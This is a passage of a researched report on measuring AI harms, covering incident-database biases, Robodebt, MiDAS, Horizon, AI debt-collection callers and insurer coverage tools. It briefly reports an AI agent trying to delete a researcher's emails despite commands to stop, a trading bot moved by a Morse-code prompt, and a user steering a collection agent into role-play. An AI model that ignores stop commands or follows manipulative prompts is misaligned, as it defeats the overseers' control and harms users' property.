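Much of the remaining difference comes from the categories. MIT's top category is a broad type of risk, while RiskNet's is one of 25 narrower subtypes. RiskNet's figures for cyberattacks and fraud, which both belong to the "malicious actors" type, add up to 29.9 per cent. That sum may count some incidents twice, because an incident can have several labels, but malicious use could well be the top broad type in RiskNet too. The gap between RiskNet's top two subtypes is also too small to trust, because the model that assigned the labels made many errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on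 subtypes, it scored only 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels.

Even a perfect count of incidents by type of risk would not let us rank the settings where AI is used, because the same type can occur in very different settings. "Lack of capability" could describe a driverless car that hits a cyclist, an insurer's system that misreads a claim or a letting agent's system that loses a rent payment.

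### Why some harms never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. Differences at each filter multiply. For example, if a dramatic harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter and a slow, obscure harm has a 50 per cent chance, their chances of passing all six are 53 per cent and less than 2 per cent. A count of incidents would then overstate the dramatic harm by a factor of 34 relative to the obscure one.

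A robotaxi crash is easily recorded as an AI incident because it happens in public and people know a computer was driving. A wrong eviction notice may go unrecorded because the tenant doesn't know that software wrote it, settles with the landlord on terms that forbid her to talk about it, or moves out. Mengesha and colleagues give a similar example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone ever naming the problem.

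Companies' disclosures add little to incident records. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) searched annual reports from 1,362 companies and found only five passages about incidents that AI had caused.

Publicity about one kind of incident can also lead to more reports of it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline described the post as a study that had found fraud "on an industrial scale". Articles like that encourage journalists to look for more deepfake fraud, and volunteers then submit the resulting stories to the AIID.

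### Separating harm from use

A raw count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, decisions made or conversations held. To separate it from the other two, Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question in a fixed form: how many harmful events of a stated kind occur in a given period among a group exposed to a particular use of AI? For example, how many tenants whose landlord uses AI to check rent payments receive an eviction notice each year for rent they have already paid?

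Suppose software handles notices for a million tenants in its first year, and 500 of them receive a wrong notice, or 5 in every 10,000. The next year it covers four million tenants, and 1,000 receive a wrong notice, or 2.5 in every 10,000. If journalists covered 2 per cent of the cases in the first year and 6 per cent in the second, because the subject had become fashionable, a database built from news reports would show 10 incidents and then 60. Its count would be six times as high, although each tenant's risk of a wrong notice had halved.

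An analyst then compares two periods and places the harm on one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep watching in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
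| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue what is already working |

The invented tenant example follows the "mitigating" trajectory, where Mengesha and colleagues also tentatively place chatbots' responses to users at risk of self-harm. Although the rate of wrong notices fell, twice as many tenants received one in the second year, and a shared fault could now reach four million tenants instead of one million. When forecasting a large incident, the growth in exposure may matter more than the fall in the rate.

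The method needs estimates of harm and exposure for each period. Direct measurements are best, followed by combined partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't report how often they try and fail. The method therefore can't classify some of the most common harms in the databases.

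### How much use there is in each setting

Driverless cars have some of the best exposure data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate per mile. The AIID, which is based on news reports, has much less data. Abraham and colleagues found only 75 driverless-car incidents in it between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. For deepfakes, they had to estimate exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Bookmarks don't show how often people run a program, or whether they run it at all.

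Mengesha and colleagues used company statements and web traffic to estimate that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They also cite a survey from December 2025 in which 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. Most of that use is outside any clinic or insurer. Among people who had asked a chatbot about their health, 72 per cent had used ChatGPT and 15 per cent had used a product from a healthcare provider.

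The public usually does not know how many decisions about debts, claims and tenancies are automated. Mentions of AI in annual reports are a poor substitute for that count. Finance has the most mentions in *The AI Risk Observatory*, but it also accounts for 461 of the 1,362 companies, and 292 of those 461 are investment funds.

The incident records include a few cases in which AI agents had real authority over email or money. In Atherton's batch, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop, and a trading bot reportedly transferred $200,000 in digital tokens after a user prompted it in Morse code. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many agents do such work without incident. The OECD's labels for autonomy don't separate agents from other AI systems. In September 2026 its software gave the highest level, "human-out-of-the-loop",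 to both Russian attack drones and the systems that recommend posts on Meta's social networks.

### Forecasting the number of incidents

In January 2026, forecasters projected that the number of recorded incidents in 2030 would be 6 to 11 times its recent level. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of events, to the AIID's yearly totals, allowing growth to speed up from 2021 and giving recent years more weight. They used a second model to divide the total among types of risk, and calculated the range from thousands of simulations. When they tested the method on 2022 to 2024, using only earlier data each time, it didn't always beat simply extending the recent average, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged.

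The projected growth of 6 to 11 times over five years requires an increase of 43 to 62 per cent every year. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025. The AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, by Atherton's count, and 109 in the three months covered by Atherton's next roundup. Another 148 followed, which puts the annual pace at about 490, roughly 35 per cent above the 2025 figure. This is a little below the projected growth rate, but the comparison is rough because many of the additions are old events.

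Even an accurate projection would be a poor guide to disasters, because it covers how many incidents people will record, not how large they will be. Suppose one in 10,000 recorded incidents kills more than fifty people. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is then under 4 per cent with 362 incidents and 33 per cent with 4,000. But if all the additional incidents are fake celebrity adverts, the chance stays under 4 per cent. A few very large events often account for most of the losses from technological accidents, and a count of mostly small events is little help in estimating how likely they are.

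### Which rankings hold up

Incident records can be used to rank what gets reported. Fraud and deepfakes are at or near the top of the English-language collections under several ways of counting. The records also show that certain failures are possible, which matters for new uses such as agents that handle money. Combined with proper data on how much a system is used, they can help show whether it is becoming safer, as with driverless cars in California.

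Incident records don't support a ranking of settings by danger, and they are weakest on the settings Goedecke named. Atherton's descriptions of the ten groups mention rent-setting and access to social benefits, but not debt collection, health insurance or evictions. AI systems in those three settings might be rare or work well, or they might be harming people who don't know that AI was involved. The incident count would be the same in each case, so the evidence on these settings has to come from court cases, official inquiries and audits.

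## Debt collection and benefit recovery

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits through an automated scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme is unusually well documented because a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, later made thousands of internal documents public. According to the Federal Court judgment on the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

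The output of Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the British Post Office's Horizon led to many false accusations, but none of these systems used a language model. They are good evidence of how organisations behave when software output points to wrongdoing, but not of how often such output from a current AI model would be wrong.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the system inferred an overpayment.

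Suppose a student receives benefits from July to December and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her annual income is A$26,000, all earned in the last 13 of the 26 fortnights. Averaging treats this as A$1,000 in every fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits, but she now appears to have hidden A$13,000.

Suppose, for simplicity, that her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The system calculates that on an income of A$1,000 she should have received only A$50, so it finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. With a 10 per cent penalty, it demands A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

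Averaging also understates her income in the months when she worked, but she drew no benefit then, so that error doesn't reduce the debt. The method is accurate for a person with a steady wage. Murphy (2021), who approved the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, thought it should have been obvious to senior officials that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent jobs. The Royal Commission's expert on averaging explained in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

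### Silence as proof

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined the file and could require an employer to supply pay records. Under Robodebt, the department sent people an income figure and told them to explain the discrepancy online. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Commission's finding that keeping staff out of the process was critical to the department's predicted savings.

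People often had to find payslips or bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* pointed out that the department could have compelled employers and banks to produce the same documents. If a person didn't reply, the system raised the debt from the average alone.

Deanna Amato, a local government worker, had no chance to reply to Centrelink's eight letters because they went to an address she had left. She learned of the debt only when Centrelink took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, Centrelink was claiming A$2,754. After she went to court, it finally contacted her old employer and her bank and worked out that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. The government conceded the case in November 2019.

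The department had increased two terms in the formula for expected harm, the chance of error and the share of errors that nobody corrected. It also had unusual powers to collect the resulting debts. It could withhold part of a person's current benefit, take money from wages or bank accounts, and ask for an order stopping a debtor from leaving the country. Software generated most of the notices ordering the tax office or a bank to hand over a debtor's money.

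### Four years of warnings

Officials knew about the central problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The version of the plan that reached a cabinet committee in March didn't mention averaging and included an assurance that the way the department assessed income would not change.

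A later pilot was a second warning. The Royal Commission concluded that, if the full scheme had followed the same pattern, 60 per cent of its planned interventions would have produced debts that were probably inaccurate. Managers tracked completed reviews and money saved, and the scheme succeeded on both measures. A tribunal that heard benefit appeals also rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else.

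By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting the errors. In January 2017, a Centrelink worker told a journalist that staff had warned of incorrect debts. The minister dictated a reply within 15 minutes of hearing about the worker's claim, but the reply did not address it.

The department paused the scheme that month to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. In April 2017, the Ombudsman decided the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. Officials had misled the Ombudsman about the 2014 legal advice. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that the method broke the law.

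The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. The Anti-Corruption Commission will not refer either official for prosecution, because important admissions they made to its investigators aren't admissible in a criminal trial.

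The time to detection was about four years and four months, even though the department's own lawyers had described the fault in advance. The errors became a public scandal after about 18 months, and the scheme ran for nearly three more years. Better monitoring software would have given managers more reports of a problem they already knew about.

### The deaths and the compensation

The Royal Commission found at least three known suicides resulting from Robodebt and was confident there had been others, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. One of the known suicides was that of a 28-year-old man in January 2017. Debt collectors had sent him six letters and called him 13 times over a A$17,000 debt that the government later cut to zero, The New Daily (2023) reported.

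Officials tried to distance his death from the department's processes. According to the Australian news agency AAP, the Commission thought officials were more concerned with controlling the story than with whether the scheme was fair or legal. No death led to a review of the whole scheme, though some may have led to a review of the individual case.

RMIT's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* rated as false the claim that the scheme caused that many deaths. The figure counts people who died after receiving a letter, whatever the cause. The number of deaths Robodebt did cause is unknown and probably can't be recovered, because someone would have to work out what part a debt played in each death.

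Despite Robodebt's size, its known deaths and the money it recovered would both fall below the American thresholds for catastrophe. The European definition might cover it, but only if the software counted as an AI system, which is doubtful because it used a fixed formula.

The government refunded the money it had taken and in 2021 settled a class action for a further A$112 million. At the time, Murphy saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful and preferred to explain it as a blunder. The Royal Commission later released documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and these allowed the lawyers to allege deliberate or reckless abuse of office.

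In June 2026, the court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it as compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Most can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence for an individual assessment. People can also claim for a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

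Ministers expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Michigan and the Post Office

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud. When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't give a satisfactory answer, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of its fully automated findings and reversed 93 per cent of them.

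Michigan's experience shows the danger of automating fraud accusations. A mismatch between two records can show that one is wrong, but fraud requires intent, which the software had no way to establish. The accusations also increased the harm in each case, because the state demanded a penalty of four times the supposed overpayment.

Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed money missing from Post Office branches when none was. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches, mostly of theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and branch managers had no access to the technical records that might have shown a fault. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

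The accused had lawyers, judges and juries, which in principle gave them far better recourse than Robodebt's victims had. These protections failed because the courts accepted the faulty record as evidence of its own accuracy.

### The AI agents that collect debts now

Private debt collectors have quickly adopted AI agents that talk on the phone. Futurism, summarising a WIRED investigation in May 2026, described a call to a man about a $266 dispute with a former landlord, which he had already settled. The caller, an AI agent named Eve used by the company ProCollect, asked whether he would like to pay by card or bank transfer.

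Eve would not connect him to a person, so he began testing its limits and got it to role-play a scenario in which his debt was a giantess. After a few minutes, the system transferred him to a human, who confirmed that he owed nothing. Someone less confident, or less sure of having paid, might have given it a card number.

Altur, a start-up that supplies AI agents for debt collection, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month. If 1 per cent of these calls were about debts that people had already paid, this one supplier would make more than 25,000 wrong calls a month. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and several calls may go to the same person. But creditors sell old debts as rows in a spreadsheet to buyers who resell them, and the record of a payment can easily get lost along the way.

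### How well AI callers persuade people to pay

A mistaken collection call does financial harm only if it leads to a payment or some later action, so it matters how persuasive AI callers are. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI callers at a large online lender in China.

In the first comparison, the company permanently assigned AI callers to nearly all overdue debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal left, and gave larger debts to human callers within six days. Debts just below and just above this limit should otherwise be similar, so a jump in repayment at the limit can be attributed to the type of caller. The gap was widest after about a month, when AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the original overdue amount than humans. After a year, they were still about 5 points behind.

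The second comparison was a randomised experiment on larger debts. AI called one group for the first five days before humans took over, while only humans called the other group. By the fifth day, AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less than humans. After humans took over, the gap narrowed to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank over the following 11 months. Borrowers first called by AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

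Choi and colleagues found that borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay on the first call they answered when the caller was an AI rather than a human. Those who did promise were also less likely to keep their word. The researchers suspect that a promise to a machine feels less binding. This is plausible, but the AI callers also had shorter conversations, so they may simply have been worse at handling complicated answers.

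These callers predate current language models. The company upgraded them five times during the study, with the largest improvement between August and October 2021. A current model understands speech far better and can answer questions the older callers couldn't, so the 9-point gap may have narrowed or disappeared. If the gap exists because people know they are talking to a machine, better models would close it only for those who can't tell. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople did, but had an 80 per cent lower success rate when they disclosed at the start of the call that they were machines.

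AI callers are less persuasive than humans, which gives some protection to a person who owes nothing, but companies still have a commercial reason to use them. In the Chinese data, AI callers were about as cost-effective as humans on small debts once the researchers counted wages. Companies used to write off these debts because human callers cost too much, and they are also the debts a person is most likely to pay just to stop the calls.

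### From an old spreadsheet to a court judgment

A wrong balance can pass through several stages, and at each one somebody could still stop it:

| Stage | How the error continues | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the debt | The seller's file omits a payment | The buyer demands the account history |
| Call | The AI agent treats the balance as fact | The agent passes any dispute to a person with access to the original records |
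| Payment | The person pays out of fear or confusion | The person asks for proof first |
| Credit report | The collector reports the debt as unpaid | The person disputes the entry and the credit bureau investigates |
| Lawsuit | The person doesn't respond and loses by default | The court checks the documents before ruling |

People who pay at the third stage usually go unnoticed, because the collector has no reason to review a paid debt. Those who refuse face credit reporting and a lawsuit.

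The lawsuit matters most because it can give a private company some of a government's power to take money from people. In most American states, a collector with a judgment can take money from a debtor's wages or bank account. Many defendants never respond, so the court may rule without anyone having contested the balance, which is the same weakness that Horizon exposed.

Suing has also become cheaper. The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) quoted Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom, who said that technology lets debt buyers profit from cases with smaller balances. An earlier report from the National Center for State Courts suggested that AI filing systems might be partly behind a rise in debt claims.

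Some courts are trying to catch bad claims, a check that protects even people who ignored every call and letter. In May 2026, Colorado's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a debt buyer had broken state law by suing without properly documenting that it owned the debt, according to AR Daily Digest (2026), a newsletter for the collections industry. The Los Angeles Superior Court is testing AI to help its staff review debt claims. In preliminary evaluations, staff using AI made 53 per cent fewer errors and took 33 per cent less time than staff without it, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

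### What the law allows collectors to do

In the United States, the main protection is the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, together with a federal rule known as Regulation F. Together they set three limits that bear directly on AI callers:

- A collector presumptively breaks the law if it calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or calls again within seven days of a conversation about it.
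- It must tell the person what the debt is and how to dispute it, normally within five days of first making contact.
- If the person disputes the debt in writing within the 30-day period that follows, the collector must stop collecting until it sends verification.

The call limit protects each debtor from harassment but doesn't restrict how many debtors a company calls. An AI system could stay well within the limit while calling a million people once each about debts they had already paid. Debtors also have to dispute a debt in writing to have the right to verification, so telling Eve that a debt is settled would not by itself oblige the collector to stop. However, the collector would break other parts of the Act if it continued to demand money it knows nobody owes.

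The Act, the main American law on debt collection, mostly covers companies that collect debts for others or buy debts already in default. It generally doesn't cover a landlord collecting its own rent or government officials recovering benefits, so it would not cover a system like Robodebt.

Federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of debt collectors, told its staff to halve their examinations of companies and focus on banks, although most debt collectors are not banks. In July 2026, AR Daily Digest (2026) described New York City's consumer agency, which licenses debt collectors there, as filling the gap left by federal regulators. But the city's new rules at that time concerned subscriptions and junk fees, so they did little about AI callers. Two House Democrats had proposed a bill that would require companies to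 disclose AI chatbots in customer service and transfer people to a human on request, with damages of up to $10,000 per violation.

People can still sue collectors themselves. On top of actual losses and legal costs, an individual can win up to $1,000, and the members of a class action can together win up to $500,000 or 1 per cent of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. If a faulty agent made a million unlawful calls, the class action limit would come to at most 50 cents a call.

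### How likely a large incident is

On the six factors, a private collector's AI agent has the advantage over Robodebt only in the number of people it can reach:

| Factor | Robodebt | A private collector's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 433,000 people in just over four years | Potentially millions of calls a month |
| Authority to act | Could dock benefits and seize tax refunds | Needs the person's consent or a court judgment to take money |
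| Shared fault | One averaging rule applied throughout | Errors differ between sellers' files, though one supplier's software could spread a fault |
| Time to detection | More than four years | Possibly one call, if the collector acts on the answer |
| Recourse | People had to disprove the debt from old records | The collector must verify a debt disputed in writing |
| Harm per case | About A$2,000 recovered on average, with far worse harm to some | Often a few hundred dollars, more after a judgment |

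This is a serious problem for Goedecke's guess as applied to private companies. If each victim wrongly paid $266, it would take about 3.8 million victims for the loss to reach $1 billion. Most people who know they owe nothing can refuse to pay, and the collector must then persuade a court. A wrongful eviction or a refused operation does more harm than a single wrong payment. Large numbers of small wrong payments are quite likely, and may be happening already, but they would probably look like a consumer scandal rather than a disaster.

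Government benefit recovery is much more likely to cause a large harmful incident than private debt collection. Governments can take money first and leave people to object afterwards, their debtors are often poor, and one rule may apply to the whole country. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people using only a simple formula, so a government could cause similar harm without a very capable AI agent.

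AI agents might reduce the errors. Centrelink found Deanna Amato's true debt by contacting her employer and her bank, which was too expensive to do for everyone when staff had to make the enquiries. AI agents could make them cheaply in every case before anyone received a demand. But checking Amato's debt first would have reduced the government's claim by A$2,752.52, and an agency under pressure to meet a savings target has little reason to pay for such checks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended remedies that don't depend on the technology. They include a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and no recovery while a person is disputing the debt, unless the law expressly allows it.

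## Health insurance and medical care

An AI system can harm patients by denying coverage or by giving the wrong care. Patients can appeal a denial, though sometimes too late to help. Wrong care, however, can do permanent harm before anyone notices the mistake.

### How a predicted stay becomes a denial

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has a private version called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per person, so the insurer keeps more money when it pays for less care. Insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must agree to cover a treatment before it begins.

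The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It is an older kind of predictive AI, not a language model. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), brought by patients and families, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million others. It then estimates how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital and sets a target discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer stops paying around that date, whatever the patient's own doctor advises.

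Even an accurate prediction can be a bad cut-off for coverage. Suppose patients with a certain kind of hip fracture need a median of 17 days in a nursing facility. If the insurer stops paying for everyone after 17 days, about half will lose coverage while they still need care. Robodebt involved a similar mistake, treating a person's average income as their income for each fortnight.

Staff could avoid this by treating the prediction as a starting point. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth instead told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. One per cent of 17 days is about four hours. If the target was an average across many patients, staff could give one patient a longer stay only by shortening another's.

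The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an industry critic's newsletter.

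UnitedHealth disputes the central allegation. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum described the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

### The lawsuit so far

In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the contract claims proceed because the court "need only review insurance documents" to resolve them, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. In its documents, UnitedHealthcare had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing by the two sides, UnitedHealth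 said the evidence would show that physicians had made them.

The court may therefore determine who made the decisions but not how many were medically wrong. If doctors signed every denial but felt they had to follow the tool's date, the court will have to decide whether that kept the promise.

A March 2026 court order should produce better evidence. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, UnitedHealth must hand over internal analyses of nH Predict, staff performance reviews and some records from as early as 2017. UnitedHealth began using the tool in 2019, so the older records could provide a baseline.

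No court has yet found that nH Predict wrongly denied anyone care. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations and opposed letting the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected (UnitedHealth Group, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). Under the magistrate judge's timetable, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to do so (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, more than five years after Lokken lost his cover.

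Other insurers face similar suits. In October 2026, patients insured by Cigna asked a California court to approve a class action on behalf of 3 million people over an automated tool for denying claims (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Automation and rising denials

UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care (nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay) rose steeply while it was automating its reviews. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the insurer initially refused 8.7 per cent of requests for this care in 2019 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent.

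Software can increase denials even when only staff can deny a request. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that either approved a request automatically or set it aside for staff. Reviews became faster and denials rose. In its minutes, the company attributed the rise to evidence against the requests that the first reviewers had missed. That may be true, but busy reviewers could also be more inclined to refuse a request because the model had set it aside.

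The Senate investigators did not establish that automation caused the overall rise, but they considered the figures troubling whether software or people were responsible. They also found that CVS, another large insurer, had tested a model designed to maximise approvals and concluded that it threatened profits. CVS called the unwanted approvals "mistakes", and an AI system tuned to avoid them would refuse more patients, including some who needed the care.

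### Why reversed denials don't give the error rate

The complaint's most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The plaintiffs base it on their belief that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed when patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies this. Even if the reversal figure is right, it isn't an error rate, because it leaves out everyone who did not appeal.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined June 2024 requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities. These insurers covered about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care. They refused 12 per cent of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the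 insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed refusals.

For every 10,000 requests, that means:

- 1,200 refusals
- 216 appeals, of which about 205 succeeded
- 984 refusals that nobody appealed

If each successful appeal corrected a real error, the share of refusals that were wrong could range from about 17 per cent, if all 984 unappealed refusals were right, to about 99 per cent, if all 984 were wrong. Wrong refusals would make up about 2 to 12 per cent of all 10,000 decisions. We can't tell from the 95 per cent reversal rate where in those ranges the true figures lie.

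People who appeal are also not a random sample of those denied. Doctors may pursue only the strongest cases, which would make the reversal rate on appeal higher than the error rate among all denials. But a confused patient with a strong case may have nobody to help her appeal. Insurers can also reverse a denial because they receive new documents or want to avoid a dispute. In a companion review reported by the AHA, a hospital trade association, some insurers' reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 per cent. This wide range probably reflects insurers' willingness to reverse themselves as well as the quality of their first decisions.

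Reviewing a random sample of refusals avoids much of this problem. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* used expert reviews of 250 refusals from one week in 2019 to estimate that 13 per cent of refused requests met Medicare's rules. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the sample was too small, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the estimate is rough but far more informative than a reversal rate. But the sample covered all types of care, and refusals of nursing care may be wrong more often.

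The plaintiffs' other widely quoted figure, that only 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, comes from a study of a different insurance market. The appeal rate for nursing facility refusals was 90 times higher. Even so, more than four in five patients who were refused this care did not appeal, so most errors would produce no complaint for the insurer to investigate.

An insurer could make its errors even harder to see by using predictions about appeals to choose whom to refuse. Its reversal rate could then fall while its wrongful denials increased. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. The Senate investigators did not show that the company used such predictions to decide whom to refuse.

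In the 2024 data, naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers decided for themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. But these figures cover admissions, while the main allegation about naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, is that it cuts stays short. The inspector general also did not test whether the tool caused the difference in refusal rates.

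### WISeR, Medicare's own experiment

In January 2026, Medicare began using AI-assisted prior authorisation in its traditional, government-run version, which had rarely required prior approval. The six-year pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in six states and covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. A different technology company reviews the requests in each state.

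Medicare has good reason to look at these services. Its average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to an analysis by health research group KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. The pilot excludes emergencies and treatments where a delay would put the patient at substantial risk. The AI cannot issue a refusal by itself, because a licensed clinician must recommend it.

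The companies' pay is more worrying, because Medicare gives them a share of the savings they produce. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), officials believe this won't encourage wrongful denials because they monitor the companies and can reduce their pay or remove them. The digital-rights group EFF sued for the pilot's records and found that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. Medicare does not pay a company for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, but the company can still profit from a wrongful denial that nobody challenges.

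The records also describe a hurried launch. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although Medicare's target was 72 hours. In Ohio, the vendor Innovaccer warned that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Wrongly approving requests would cost Medicare money but would not deny patients care.

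Doctors appear to correct many of the first-stage decisions. In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians approved more than half of the requests that had initially failed. If they had simply accepted the first-stage decisions, more than a fifth of all requests would have gone from approved to not approved.

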